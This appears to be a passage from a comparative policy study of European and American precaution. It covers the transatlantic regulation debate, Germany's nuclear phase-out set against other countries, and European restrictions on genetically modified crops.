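Wiener thinks the basic version of the precautionary principle is unobjectionable but not much help, because every decision is made under uncertainty and the principle gives no guidance on what to do. In 1998, a group of activists and scholars issued a stronger version at Wingspread in Wisconsin. It requires whoever proposes an activity to show that it is safe. Taken literally, with "no harm" as the standard, this requirement would stop nearly everything, including medicine.

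American courts have accepted precaution too, without using the name. In 1976 a federal appeals court let the EPA limit lead in gasoline while scientists still disagreed about the harm. But in 1980, in a case about benzene in workplaces, the Supreme Court held that the workplace safety agency had to show a "significant risk" before it could regulate. American agencies then turned to numerical risk assessment. European courts have generally been more lenient with regulators. In 2002 one upheld a ban on feeding the antibiotic virginiamycin to farm animals, although the EU's scientific committee had advised against the ban. The court did say that regulators may not act on "mere conjecture".

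Morag-Levine (2014), in *The History of Precaution*, distinguishes two often confused meanings of the precautionary principle. The prescriptive version requires governments to act strictly against uncertain risks, while the permissive version only allows them to, and protects them from judges and trade tribunals that ask for more proof. She argues that transatlantic disputes have mostly concerned the permissive version. In the case of hormone-treated beef, for example, the EU was defending its right to a ban before the World Trade Organization. Attempts to use the principle to force a reluctant European regulator to act are much rarer and mostly fail.

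Morag-Levine uses legal history to explain why European and American officials differ in what they are permitted to do. In nineteenth-century Britain and America, judges decided whether a factory's smoke was a nuisance, and critics attacked Continental-style administrators as a threat to the constitution. American judges still expect the final say on whether a risk justifies a rule. Britain fits this explanation poorly, since it shares the common law but gives its officials far more discretion. Still, if she is right, European officials can act on weaker evidence than American officials can, though how often they want to remains an open question.

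### Did strictness cross the Atlantic?

The best-known answer comes from Vogel's *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), which argues that the United States was generally stricter than Europe from about 1960 to 1990 and that the EU has generally been stricter since. Vogel gives some of the evidence in *How the United States Became a Regulatory Laggard*, a 2013 brief for the Scholars Strategy Network. His examples of early American strictness include a 1958 ban on food additives that cause cancer, the world's toughest standards for approving medicines, set in 1962, and limits on car exhaust and on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. For the later period, he points to the carbon emissions market that Europe created in 2003, which covered more than 11,000 power plants and factories, and to a similar American bill that stalled in 2010.

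Europe's overtaking of the United States in chemical regulation, supposedly the clearest reversal, is less clear in what the laws required. TSCA is supposed to have put the United States ahead in 1976, and REACH to have put Europe ahead thirty years later. But Europe already required a basic set of tests on new chemicals in the early 1980s, when TSCA required none. The United States led more in banning particular substances and in attention to cancer.

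Vogel attributes the shift to three political changes. European voters became more worried about consumer and environmental risks, while American public pressure eased. Republicans and Democrats, who had once passed environmental laws together, became divided. And European officials became more willing to act on uncertain science just as American officials began to insist on formal risk assessment. He rejects national culture as an explanation, arguing that "a variable cannot be explained by a constant". This is a serious objection to the idea of risk culture, because a lasting habit cannot by itself explain why Europe and the United States swapped places within twenty years.

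His explanation also has gaps. *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013) points out that American presidents were already requiring agencies to weigh costs against benefits around 1980, and that the EU adopted the practice after 2001. Neither date fits a shift around 1990. The 2016 rewrite of TSCA doesn't fit the polarization explanation either, because the House passed it 403 to 12.

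Jonathan Wiener, an American law professor, and Michael Rogers, a former adviser at the European Commission, argued in 2002 that Europe and the United States are both highly precautionary, but about different things. Europe has been stricter on climate change and hormones in beef. The United States has been stricter on smoking, teenage drinking, fine particles in the air, terrorism and the risk of spreading mad cow disease through donated blood.

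### A hundred risks drawn at random

Anyone can extend such lists, so Hammitt and colleagues tried to avoid hand-picking examples. They gathered 403 lists of risks from 252 sources, mostly academic studies of what people worry about. Dropping entries from other regions and merging duplicates left 2,878 distinct risks, from crime and car crashes to pollution and medical treatment. They then drew 100 at random.

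For each risk, the research team compared the rules in force in Europe and the United States in every year from 1970 to 2004. A year scored +1 if Europe's rules were stricter, −1 if the American rules were, and 0 if they were tied or the team could not tell. This is the standard measure of relative precaution, meaning how early and how strictly one jurisdiction regulates a hazard compared with another. It captures earliness because each year between one side's regulating and the other's catching up counts toward the side that acted first. Two researchers scored everything separately and then agreed on a common figure. They also rated their confidence from 0 to 3, and the team preferred scores weighted by those ratings.

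Averaged over all the risks and years, the weighted score was 0.04 and the unweighted score −0.02, both statistically indistinguishable from zero. The 95 percent range for the weighted average, calculated from the published figures, is roughly −0.03 to 0.11 on a scale from −1 to +1, so a large overall gap between Europe and the United States is unlikely.

| Pattern, 1970–2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
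| Equally strict throughout (including 12 with no information) | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Moved toward greater European strictness | 21 |
| Moved toward greater American strictness | 14 |
| Went back and forth, or followed another pattern | 12 |

Europe became slightly stricter relative to the United States after 1990. Between the first five years and the last five, the weighted average rose by 0.06 and the unweighted average by 0.12. This is equivalent to three to six of every 100 risks switching from stricter American rules to stricter European ones while the rest stayed the same. Only five of the 100 risks made that full switch, and one switched the other way. The shift was largest for ecological risks, at 0.19, and Vogel draws many of his examples from roughly this area.

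The United States was clearly stricter in a few categories, notably alcohol, tobacco and other drugs. Europe tended to be stricter on the eight toxic substances in the sample, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The method has weaknesses, many of which Hammitt and colleagues list themselves. They compared rules on paper and ignored enforcement. The American team could find old American rules more easily than old European ones, which could exaggerate early American strictness. Scoring unknown cases as ties pulls the average toward zero. The two scorers differed by 0.10 on average, more than the weighted drift they were trying to detect, though both found a drift in the same direction. The data end in 2004, so they exclude REACH, the most cited European law of the period, which the EU adopted in 2006.

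### Do some risks matter more than others?

Critics accepted most of this evidence but doubted that it answered the question. Burgess (2013), in *Missing the Wood for the Trees?*, preferred Vogel's account because it better fitted European politics, in which precaution had become part of the continent's identity. Wiener and colleagues reply that identity and rhetoric are worth studying but differ from rules, which seems right but incomplete.

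Vogel objected that his claim concerned only risks to health, safety and the environment that businesses cause. Wiener and colleagues judged that at least 80 of the 100 risks in their sample met that description. These included all five complete reversals, so counting only these risks raised the share of complete reversals from 5 percent to 6.

The harder objection is that the sample counts every risk equally, so a rule on a minor hazard weighs as much as one on air pollution. Vogel and Burgess both suspected that weighting risks by importance would show a larger European shift toward precaution. Wiener and colleagues answer that smoking and fine particles kill more people than almost any other risk in either book, and that the United States has been stricter on both since 1990. They add that the 5 or 6 percent of risks on which Europe became relatively more cautious would have to be many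 times more important than the rest for weighting to show a large shift.

This last step is weaker than it looks. The 5 percent covers only complete reversals. The team counted 21 risks that moved toward greater European strictness and 14 that moved the other way, so a fairly modest difference in importance between the two groups could change the size of the drift, or even its direction. Neither side had weighted the sample by importance. The random draw is good evidence against a general European caution across all hazards, but much weaker evidence about the few large technological hazards that people have in mind when they compare AI with chemicals.

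### Do Americans and Europeans feel differently about risk?

Vogel and Wiener compared laws, but the publics may differ even where the laws do not. Weber and Ancker (2010) reviewed the psychological evidence in *Risk Perceptions and Risk Attitudes in the United States and Europe*. They separated how large a risk seems to a person from how willing that person is to accept a risk of that perceived size. Two people may refuse the same gamble for different reasons, one because he is timid and the other because he thinks the odds are worse.

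Elke Weber and Christopher Hsee asked people in China, the United States, Germany and Poland how risky they thought various investments were and how much they would pay for them. The Chinese saw the least risk and offered the most. The Americans saw the most risk and offered the least, the reverse of the usual stereotype, and the Germans were closer to the Chinese than to the Americans. Once Weber and Hsee accounted for how risky people thought each investment was, the national differences disappeared.

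People who can count on relatives or a welfare state to cushion a loss may see less danger in taking a risk. One study supports this idea. Chinese participants took more risks than Americans with money, but not with a term paper or a painkiller, where nobody else can absorb the loss.

These results fit selective precaution quite well. If countries differ in how big each danger looks to them, one country need not be more anxious about everything. A recent disaster or a reassuring safety net can change how people see one hazard without changing how they see the others. Weber and Ancker give the example of Toronto's outbreak of the lung disease SARS. Canadians then worried more about SARS than about terrorism, while Americans worried more about terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

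But the evidence is thin for anything beyond money. Most of the experiments used investments or lotteries, and the participants were often students. Weber and Ancker also say that more research is needed on how such perceptions affect government policy. One result does bear on catastrophe. When business students and financial analysts judged lotteries, the chance of losing mattered more to the Dutch and American participants, and the size of the loss mattered more to those from Hong Kong and Taiwan. On that measure, the divide was between East Asia and the West, with the Dutch and Americans on the same side.

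## Why did Germany give up nuclear power when others kept it?

Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, while Japan and South Korea, like France, still run theirs. If East Asians generally gave more weight to the size of a possible loss, Japan and South Korea should have been warier of nuclear power than Germany. All four countries built reactors with generous state support, and in the 1990s nuclear power supplied a similar share of electricity in Germany (29 percent) and Japan (27 percent). Nuclear power is the closest precedent for the dispute over catastrophic AI, because in both cases people mainly fear an unlikely but potentially enormous disaster.

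### Wyhl and Kalkar

The German campaign against nuclear power began in the early 1970s, when the state government of Baden-Württemberg wanted a reactor at Wyhl, a village in the wine country along the Rhine. Local winegrowers feared that mist from its cooling towers would spoil their grapes. Students and professionals from nearby Freiburg joined them, and in February 1975 opponents occupied the building site. Schreurs (2014), in *The Ethics of Nuclear Energy*, describes a struggle of about ten years that also involved lawsuits, petitions, letters from Protestant clergy and anti-nuclear election candidates. The state eventually dropped the project. At other sites police and protesters clashed violently, and Schreurs thinks the state's use of force made many people doubt whether it would listen to them. Anger at the state contributed to the founding of the Green Party.

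Opponents also needed their own scientists, because the government and utilities employed most of the people who understood reactors. In 1977 activists from the Wyhl campaign helped found the Öko-Institut in Freiburg, which could check official calculations. In 1979 the premier of Lower Saxony invited critical scientists from several countries to debate the industry's experts about a plant at Gorleben that would have extracted plutonium from spent fuel. He concluded that the plant was safe enough but politically impossible to build.

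A man who owned a farm within a mile of Kalkar, near the Dutch border, sued to stop a fast breeder reactor, a type designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it consumes. An appeals court thought that parliament should have set more concrete rules for something so dangerous, and it referred the question to Germany's Constitutional Court. The court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) is the leading decision on residual risk, the chance of an accident that remains after a plant's operator has taken every precaution that science and technology allow.

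The judges upheld the Atomic Energy Act. They held that only the legislature could decide whether Germany should use nuclear energy at all, and that it had done so. The legislature did not have to set detailed safety limits, because rigid limits would soon fall behind the science. Officials could license a reactor even though nobody could rule out an accident with absolute certainty, but the probability of an accident had to be as low as possible, and the greater the possible harm, the lower that probability had to be.

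Suppose officials tolerate a yearly chance of one in 100 for an accident that kills ten people. If the tolerated chance falls in proportion to the harm, an accident that kills 100,000 people must have a yearly chance below one in a million. Both limits allow an average of a tenth of a death per year. The court did not prescribe this or any other ratio.

The opponents lost the case, but the judges said that the legislature might have to reconsider its choice if circumstances changed, and would have to act if the feared dangers became probable. Builders finished the Kalkar reactor in 1985, but it never ran. By then the governing party in North Rhine-Westphalia opposed nuclear power, and the state refused an operating license. The project ended in 1991.

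### Jonas and Beck

*The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), by the philosopher Hans Jonas, was one of two German books that gave the fear of catastrophe intellectual standing. Jonas, who had fled Germany in 1933, argued that modern technology can do irreversible harm far into the future, and that people's power to act now exceeds their ability to predict the consequences. He also thought people recognize what they value most clearly when they imagine losing it. He therefore recommended a "heuristics of fear", in which people deliberately picture the worst outcome to learn what they must protect. Where forecasts conflict and the stakes are high enough, he wanted decision makers to give more weight to the gloomy forecast. He reasoned that people may gamble with their own possessions, but nobody has the right to gamble with the existence of humanity, and future generations cannot consent.

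This argument is weaker against reactors than its popularity in Germany suggests. Jonas meant the rule for technologies that threaten humanity's existence or essential character, and even a terrible meltdown would threaten neither. Refusing nuclear power also has a worst case, especially if coal replaces it. The rule applies more directly to AI, which some claim could cause human extinction.

The sociologist Ulrich Beck published *Risk Society* in 1986, within months of the Chernobyl disaster. It argued that politics in industrial countries was increasingly about who bears hazards as well as who gets wealth. People cannot see or smell radiation, so they depend on experts to know whether they are in danger. When those experts declare a risk acceptable, they are also judging what other people ought to put up with, and Beck thought citizens without scientific training were entitled to dispute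 that judgment. He also pointed out that private insurers would not cover the full cost of a nuclear disaster, even as engineers called the risk negligible. But insurers may refuse because a single loss could bankrupt them, however improbable it is, so their refusal is weak evidence of how likely a disaster is.

Protesters occupied Wyhl four years before Jonas's book appeared and eleven years before Beck's, so neither book started the movement. The books probably helped it by making an existing fear respectable among politicians, clergy and journalists.

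### Chernobyl on both sides of the Rhine

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986 and spread radioactive material across Europe. Koopmans and Duyvendak (1995), in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, used the accident as a natural experiment. They counted anti-nuclear protests and their participants in West Germany, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland from 1975 to 1989, using one national newspaper from each country. If people protest because something alarming has happened to them, protest should have risen in all four countries.

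After Chernobyl, protest surged only in West Germany. Swiss demonstrations grew more modestly, the small rise in French protests brought no significant increase in participants, and Dutch protest did not change. Fallout does not explain this pattern well. Average radiation doses were highest in countries such as Austria, Finland and Italy, and West Germany's were similar to Switzerland's. At Kehl, on the German bank of the Rhine, the authorities told children not to play on the grass and lettuces went unharvested, while French officials across the bridge in Strasbourg declared very similar lettuces harmless.

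Koopmans and Duyvendak attribute the German reaction to politics, not to a national tendency toward hysteria. A campaign against a reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria had drawn 80,000 people to a demonstration less than a month before the accident. The Social Democrats (SPD), the largest opposition party, already opposed the plant and within months called for Germany to abandon nuclear power within ten years. In France, every major party still supported reactors. The Dutch government, facing an election, quickly postponed a decision on new plants, which left the country's weak anti-nuclear movement with nothing to oppose.

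Contrary to the usual account, some scholars argue that movements that managed to block or delay reactors changed public opinion, so widespread fear was partly a result of successful protest. If they are right, surveys showing that Germans are unusually worried about nuclear power are not enough by themselves to show that a cautious culture caused the exit.

### Kitschelt's four democracies

This explanation raises the question of why the German movement was stronger. Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) compares France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. Early in the debate, very similar alliances of industry and officials promoted nuclear power in all four countries, and similar kinds of activists opposed it. Kitschelt therefore looked to the political systems to explain the movements' different fortunes, asking how open each system was to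 new demands and how capable each state was of carrying out its chosen policies.

| Country | Openness to new demands | Capacity to carry out policy | Opponents' main methods | Outcome by the mid-1980s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | High | High | Parties, elections and a referendum | Government changed its policy |
| United States | High | Low | Hearings, lobbying and lawsuits | Delay and stalemate |
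| France | Low | High | Demonstrations and confrontation | Little change |
| West Germany | Low | Low | Lawsuits and confrontation | Delay and stalemate |

In West Germany, the established parties shut out opponents of nuclear power, which drove them to protest in the streets and form their own party. But the federal system and the courts gave them many places to obstruct a project. Kitschelt warns against overrating the courts, since no appeals court in West Germany or the United States had permanently revoked a nuclear license. Lawsuits mostly caused delays, which were expensive for utilities.

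Kitschelt also considered an economic explanation, that governments protect nuclear power where the domestic energy industry is too weak to manage without help. This fits France and the United States, but Sweden and West Germany also had comparatively weak energy industries and still retreated from a full commitment to nuclear power.

The scheme has only one country in each of its four categories, so anything else peculiar to a country could explain its outcome equally well. Later events also fit the scheme poorly. Sweden, which had seemed the most responsive to opponents, voted in a 1980 referendum to phase out nuclear power but still runs reactors and plans more. West Germany's stalemate ended with all reactors closed, mainly because the excluded anti-nuclear movement had created a party that eventually entered government.

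### Why the Social Democrats agreed

The Greens entered national government in 1998 as the SPD's junior partner, and ending nuclear power was their central demand. A 2002 law banned new reactors and limited existing ones to an average life of 32 years. *Comparing electricity transitions* (Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2017) explains why the much larger SPD agreed, and why nothing similar happened in Japan.

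Electricity demand was stagnant in Germany in the 1990s, so nuclear power and coal were competing for the same customers. The SPD had long-standing ties to coal regions, and a nuclear exit protected coal plants from a competitor that could be promoted as climate-friendly. Coal received about €35 billion in subsidies between 1997 and 2003. German reactor builders had gone years without a domestic order, and Siemens sold its reactor business to a French company in 2001. Utilities still wanted to run their nuclear plants, but few manufacturers were left to help them oppose the exit.

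Japan's situation was almost the reverse of Germany's. The two countries used similar amounts of electricity in 1970, but by 2010 Japan used almost 80 percent more than Germany. Japan had little coal, and because its grid was isolated, it could not import power from its neighbors as Germany could. It built 15 reactors in the 1990s, when Germany connected none, and about 80,000 people worked in its nuclear industry in 2010. Closing the reactors would have harmed a strong industry and increased Japan's dependence on imported fuel.

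Cherp and colleagues deliberately left social movements and public opinion out of their analysis, so their results cannot show that these were unimportant. The coal alliance explains why the SPD accepted the Greens' demand, but not why there was a Green party to make it. However, they also report that Japanese opponents prevented more than half of the country's planned reactors from finding a site. Anti-nuclear feeling was strong in Japan too, which makes a cultural explanation less convincing.

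### Fukushima and the Ethics Commission

In 2010 a coalition led by the Christian Democrats (CDU) extended the lives of seven older reactors by eight years and of the other ten by fourteen. Hundreds of thousands of people protested. Less than six months later, in March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, and Chancellor Angela Merkel ordered Germany's oldest reactors offline. Two weeks after the accident, voters in Baden-Württemberg, long a CDU stronghold, gave Germany its first Green state premier.

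Merkel also appointed a 17-member Ethics Commission. It included Beck, Schreurs, a cardinal, a bishop, the head of the chemical company BASF and the leader of the union that represents miners, but nobody from the nuclear industry or an environmental campaign group. The commission is a good example of the representative committees that Jasanoff thinks Germans trust, although the choice of members probably made agreement easier.

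The Ethics Commission for Safe Energy Supply's *Germany's energy transition* (2011) concedes that Fukushima changed people's perception of the risks of nuclear energy, not the risks themselves. The accident had happened in a high-tech country, and the tsunami exceeded what the plant's designers had planned for. The commission argued that calculated accident probabilities hold only within such design assumptions.

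Some members of the commission rejected nuclear power categorically. They argued that engineers make roads safer by learning from crashes, but a society cannot learn about the worst nuclear accident by having one, and nobody may ask other people to bear such a loss. Others held that every energy source carries risks and that the only sensible course is to compare them. Both groups agreed that Germany should close its reactors as soon as less risky sources could replace them. The commission added that it is "not unreasonable" to treat one huge disaster as worse than many small accidents with the same average toll, rejecting the view that risk is simply probability multiplied by harm.

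Schreurs recalls a calculation from the discussions. If each reactor has a Chernobyl-scale disaster once in 10,000 years, the world's roughly 430 reactors should produce one about every 25 years. On the same assumption, Germany's 17 reactors would produce one about every 590 years, and the commission's members thought these reactors were probably among the safest. The calculation is therefore a much stronger reason to worry about nuclear power worldwide than to close the German plants.

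The commission also compared nuclear power with what might replace it, and judged even fossil fuels somewhat less risky, provided that Germany met its climate targets. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha later estimated that fossil fuels replaced much of the lost nuclear output, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. The commission had treated rare disasters as a special category of harm, which made steady, unseen deaths from pollution easier to overlook.

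Parliament passed the exit law in the summer of 2011. Cherp and colleagues point out that it essentially restored the 2002 schedule. Schreurs thinks that the 2010 extension might have survived without Fukushima. Both can be right, because the accident revived a plan that the Greens and SPD had already negotiated, at a time when the CDU could no longer defend the extension. The final closures slipped from December 2022 to April 2023 because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had caused an energy crisis. By then, 59 percent of Germans said in a poll for the broadcaster ARD that the exit was wrong.

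### The countries that kept their reactors

France faced large and sometimes violent protests in the 1970s, but its government kept building reactors. French Greens won concessions when Socialist governments needed their support, including the closure of the Superphénix breeder reactor after 1997. A 2015 law set a target of cutting nuclear power's share of electricity from about three-quarters to half by 2025. In 2022, President Emmanuel Macron announced six new reactors and an option for eight more, and parliament abolished the target the following year.

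South Korea associated reactors with national development. *Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim 2009) compares South Korea with the United States using the idea of a sociotechnical imaginary, a shared picture of the society a technology is supposed to create. The American state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that could get out of control and needed "containment". The South Korean state promoted "atoms for development", the idea that mastering the technology would make the country prosperous and strong. Jasanoff and Kim argue that these pictures led to very different responses to accidents such as Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, the partial meltdown in Pennsylvania in 1979. South Korean pride in nuclear technology was still visible in December 2009, when a Korean consortium won an $18.6 billion contract to build reactors in the United Arab Emirates. According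 to *Where Is the Nuclear Nation Going?*, the president's approval rating then rose from around 30 to almost 50 percent.

National pride did not prevent local resistance in South Korea. From 2003, residents of Buan, a rural town, fought a planned nuclear waste site until the government moved it elsewhere. *Containing the Atom* suggests that such disputes would not change national policy, and for a while they did not. But in 2017 President Moon Jae-in promised to phase out nuclear power. A panel of 471 citizens then voted to finish two partly built reactors, although a narrower majority wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power. Moon's successor dropped the phase-out in 2022. Lee Jae-myung, who took office in 2025 and comes from Moon's party, kept a plan for two more large reactors.

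Japan kept nuclear power even though the Fukushima accident happened there. Every reactor was offline by May 2012, and the government proposed to abandon nuclear power by the end of the 2030s, but it lost the election that December. The next government restored a role for reactors, and in 2025 Japan dropped its official aim of reducing dependence on them as far as possible. In early 2026 the company that had run the Fukushima plant restarted one of its other reactors. Money helps to explain why towns were willing to host reactors. State payments for siting plants, most of which went to host communities, grew from about ¥10 billion a year in the mid-1970s to between ¥120 billion and ¥180 billion in the 1990s and 2000s. Park and Sovacool argue in *The contested politics of the Asian atom* that nuclear facilities tend to end up in remote and economically marginal places.

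### What the reversals mean for risk culture

Vogel's objection to cultural explanations applies here too, since each of these countries changed course at least once in about fifteen years. Elections and energy prices fit the timing better than culture does. German opinion also shifted. In January 2026, Friedrich Merz, the CDU chancellor, called the exit a serious strategic mistake.

Risk culture could explain why Germany has not reopened any reactors despite the energy crisis and the change in opinion, but there were also practical and political obstacles. The utilities were already dismantling the plants, trained staff had left, and Merz governs with the SPD. When a decision is expensive to reverse, it can outlast the majority that made it and look from outside like a settled national attitude. The idea of the imaginary holds up somewhat better, because it describes how governments justify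 their choices. South Korean leaders, for example, kept talking about exports and growth after 2022. But the idea fits Moon's phase-out and its cancellation equally well, so it explains neither.

### What made the warning succeed

The four elements that mattered in Germany were local sites, counter-experts, a political party with a stake in the issue and a visible accident. Each also appeared in at least one country that kept its reactors.

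| | Germany | France | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Local victory** | Wyhl | Plogoff, 1981 | Over half of planned reactors | Buan waste site |
| **Independent experts** | Öko-Institut, 1977 | GSIEN, a scientists' group, 1975 | Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, 1975 | Environmental groups |
| **Party in national office** | Greens, 1998–2005 | Greens, 1997–2002 and 2012–14 | Democratic Party, until 2012 | Democratic Party, 2017–22 |
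| **Accident that moved national policy** | Chernobyl and Fukushima | None | Fukushima | Fukushima, weakly |

Public worry alone does not explain why Germany gave up nuclear power, because it was also common in countries that kept it. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy* concludes that neither critical public opinion nor large protests are enough to change policy. In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb studied 18 rich countries in the period before Chernobyl and found that outcomes depended on public opinion together with conflict among elites, political institutions and how achievable the movement's goal was.

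Germany differed from other countries in the timing of events. Its local groups and experts had been working on the issue for a decade when Chernobyl happened, and the Greens were already in parliament. By the time the Greens entered government, the reactor industry was weak and a powerful rival stood to gain from its closure. After Fukushima, politicians could simply restore an earlier exit law. Japan suffered far more from that accident, but the party that proposed an exit there lost power within two years, and the country had no comparable law to restore.

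## Why did Europe restrict genetically modified crops when the United States did not?

France and Germany adopted different policies on nuclear reactors, but both ended up stricter than the United States on genetically modified (GM) crops. Scientists make these crops by inserting genes, often from another species, usually so that the plants survive a weedkiller or kill the insects that eat them. American farmers first planted them on a large scale in 1996. By 2000 the United States grew about two-thirds of the world's GM crops, while the EU had stopped approving new ones.

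### Regulating the plant or the method

In the 1980s the Reagan White House decided that genetic modification was not in itself a reason for special rules. Its Coordinated Framework of 1986 left GM products to three agencies under existing laws. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulated food, the Department of Agriculture regulated plants, and the EPA regulated crops that make their own pesticide. The agencies were to judge the finished product, regardless of how breeders had made it. In 1994 the FDA found a slow-ripening GM tomato as safe as ordinary tomatoes. It did not require a special label for the tomato or a full review of later GM foods.

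The European Community took the opposite approach in 1990, when a directive based regulation on how an organism was made. Anyone who wanted to release a genetically engineered organism needed approval, even if the result was ordinary. A company sent an environmental risk assessment to one national government, and any other member government could object. Even after approval, a government with reason to suspect danger could provisionally ban the product on its own territory.

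Opponents in Europe had several chances to stop each crop. In December 1996 the European Commission approved a Swiss company's insect-resistant maize, although France was the only member state in favour. Austria and Luxembourg banned the maize within months. Then in June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU tightened its rules on labelling and tracing. A fixed national temperament does not easily explain how France went from the maize's only supporter to a leader of the blockade within three years.

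Erik Millstone's *Regulatory diversity*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, dates the EU's halt in approvals from October 1998 to August 2003. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, and in 2006 a panel ruled that the EU had unduly delayed approvals. The panel did not rule on whether the crops were safe.

In 2001 the EU replaced its 1990 directive with a stricter one. Millstone points out that biotechnology companies had asked for a review of the old one, expecting looser rules. Since 2003 a food has needed a label if more than 0.9 percent of any ingredient is GM. Since 2015 governments have also been able to ban the planting of an approved crop for reasons such as land use or farm policy, without claiming that it is dangerous. Seventeen countries and several regions soon did so. Farmers in the EU now grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant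 maize approved in 1998, and most of it is grown in Spain.

Europe is much less strict about GM animal feed, where restrictions would cost the most. Its farmers use tens of millions of tonnes of imported soy a year, most of it GM, and meat from animals raised on it needs no GM label.

### Three countries, three framings

European countries also differed from one another. Jasanoff (2005), in *In the democracies of DNA*, compares how the United States, Britain and Germany handled GM crops, abortion, fertility treatment and embryonic stem cells. She argues that each country saw biotechnology differently. Americans saw it as a stream of products that markets and courts could deal with. The British saw it as a new process whose effects were still poorly understood, so experts had to supervise it. Germans saw it as a program that joined science, industry and the state, and they wanted the law to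 set its limits in advance.

| | United States | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Object of concern** | Products | The process | The alliance of science, industry and state |
| **Who settles doubts** | Markets, then courts | Expert bodies | The legislature |
| **GM crops by 2004** | Widely grown | One approved and two refused | Allowed, with a public register and strict liability |
| **Embryonic stem cells by 2005** | Federal money only for cell lines that existed in August 2001 | Research allowed on embryos up to about 14 days old | Imported cells only, created before a cut-off date |

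Britain began with fairly permissive rules. After the public lost confidence in the late 1990s, the government set up a broad advisory commission and held a national debate called *GM Nation?* In 2004 it approved one weedkiller-resistant maize, but the manufacturer withdrew the crop within weeks because it thought the conditions of approval made the maize uneconomic. German politicians, who faced no comparable outcry, passed a law that year requiring a public register of GM fields and making GM growers pay neighbors whose harvests they contaminated. The Constitutional Court upheld the law in 2010.

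Jasanoff's account explains the form of these decisions well, including why Britain responded to a crisis with a new committee and Germany with a statute. It has more trouble explaining why the United States, supposedly the country most open to biological novelty, restricted federal funding for stem cell research. Jasanoff attributes this to President George W. Bush's need to keep religious conservatives in his coalition. She may be right, but if electoral politics can explain any policy that goes against the national style, it is difficult to say what policy would be evidence against her account.

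### Who stood to gain and lose

Protecting farmers seems a poor explanation for Europe's restrictions. The American share of Europe's maize imports fell from 86 percent in 1995 to 12 percent in 1999, but Europe grew nearly all the maize it needed, so its farmers had little to gain from keeping American maize out. Europe produced no more than about 12 percent of the soy it used, and its livestock farmers wanted cheap feed. The big French farmers' union and the large British farming interests favored GM seeds.

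The protectionist explanation does not fit seed companies any better. Critics mainly targeted the American firm Monsanto, but European companies such as Novartis, Zeneca and Rhône-Poulenc were also developing GM crops and lost their home market. European biotechnology firms had lobbied for light rules and against compulsory labels. The EU therefore imposed strict rules on some of its own leading firms over their objections, which should weaken an explanation based on producers' interests.

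The behavior of retailers is a more promising explanation. *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (Gaskell 2000) describes how a small British supermarket chain, whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, removed GM ingredients from its products. Larger chains followed, mainly to protect their competitive position. People in British focus groups took the withdrawals as proof that the food had been unsafe. Millstone attributes a similar effect to the labels that the EU introduced in 1997. Manufacturers had been willing to use GM ingredients until then, but when shoppers said they would avoid labelled products, retailers refused to stock them. Supermarkets lost almost nothing by doing this because their customers had never asked for GM ingredients.

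American shoppers had no such labels. In August 1999 only a third of Americans knew that supermarkets sold GM food. About 74 percent of the people the FDA surveyed around 2000 wanted it labelled, according to Millstone, but the Clinton administration, which opposed labels, never published the result. So Americans were calm about GM food partly because of how their government regulated it. But labels alone do not turn people against GM food. Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk found in 2018 that opposition fell in Vermont after the state made labels compulsory.

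Economic interests probably do more to explain why the difference lasted than how it began. By the end of the 1990s, American farmers were planting GM varieties on about a third of their maize land and more than half of their soybean land, so a ban would have hurt a large and well-organized group. In most of Europe, hardly any farmers had planted the crops, so few would have lost anything from a ban.

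### Mad cow disease

On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. Officials had spent years assuring the public that British beef was safe. Jasanoff reports that the government's expert advisers had been wrong about the danger and had concealed their own uncertainty. The first American GM soybeans reached Europe that autumn, unlabelled and mixed with ordinary ones, and officials like those who had vouched for the beef declared them safe.

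European regulators had failed before. *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops* describes how blood contaminated with HIV reached patients in several countries, and how courts in Western Europe and Japan convicted some of the officials responsible. People who remembered such scandals had reason to doubt new assurances that genetically modified crops were safe.

Mad cow disease was probably not the main cause, because opposition to GM food was not strongest where the disease was worst. Britain had by far the most infected cattle, yet Gaskell found that British opposition in 1999 was exactly at the European average, with opponents making up 53 percent of people with a settled view. In Ireland and Portugal, which had the most cases in the EU after Britain, the figures were 44 and 45 percent. The most hostile countries were Greece, at 81 percent, and Austria and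 Luxembourg, at 70 percent. Neither Greece nor Austria found an infected cow until 2001.

The scandal could have damaged trust even in countries with healthy herds, because the news spread, Britain had exported beef, and Brussels shared the blame. But a shock felt across Europe cannot explain why the Greeks were so much more hostile than the Dutch, only 25 percent of whom were opponents. Gaskell points to an intensive Greek campaign that included supermarket boycotts.

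Marris, Wynne and colleagues held focus groups in five countries for *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (2001), and described the claim that BSE had destroyed trust as a myth about public opinion. Participants often talked about the scandal, but as a typical example of how institutions behave. On this reading, it confirmed existing distrust.

Later evidence also suggests that mad cow disease mattered more as a trigger than as a lasting cause. According to Nanowerk's summary, *Europeans and biotechnologies in 2010* (2010), that year's Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, found that the crisis of confidence of the 1990s no longer dominated public views, but opposition to GM food remained entrenched. When the United States found its first infected cow in December 2003, Americans did not turn against GM crops. The comparison is limited, however, because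 that cow had harmed nobody and no American official had spent years denying the danger.

### What the opponents objected to

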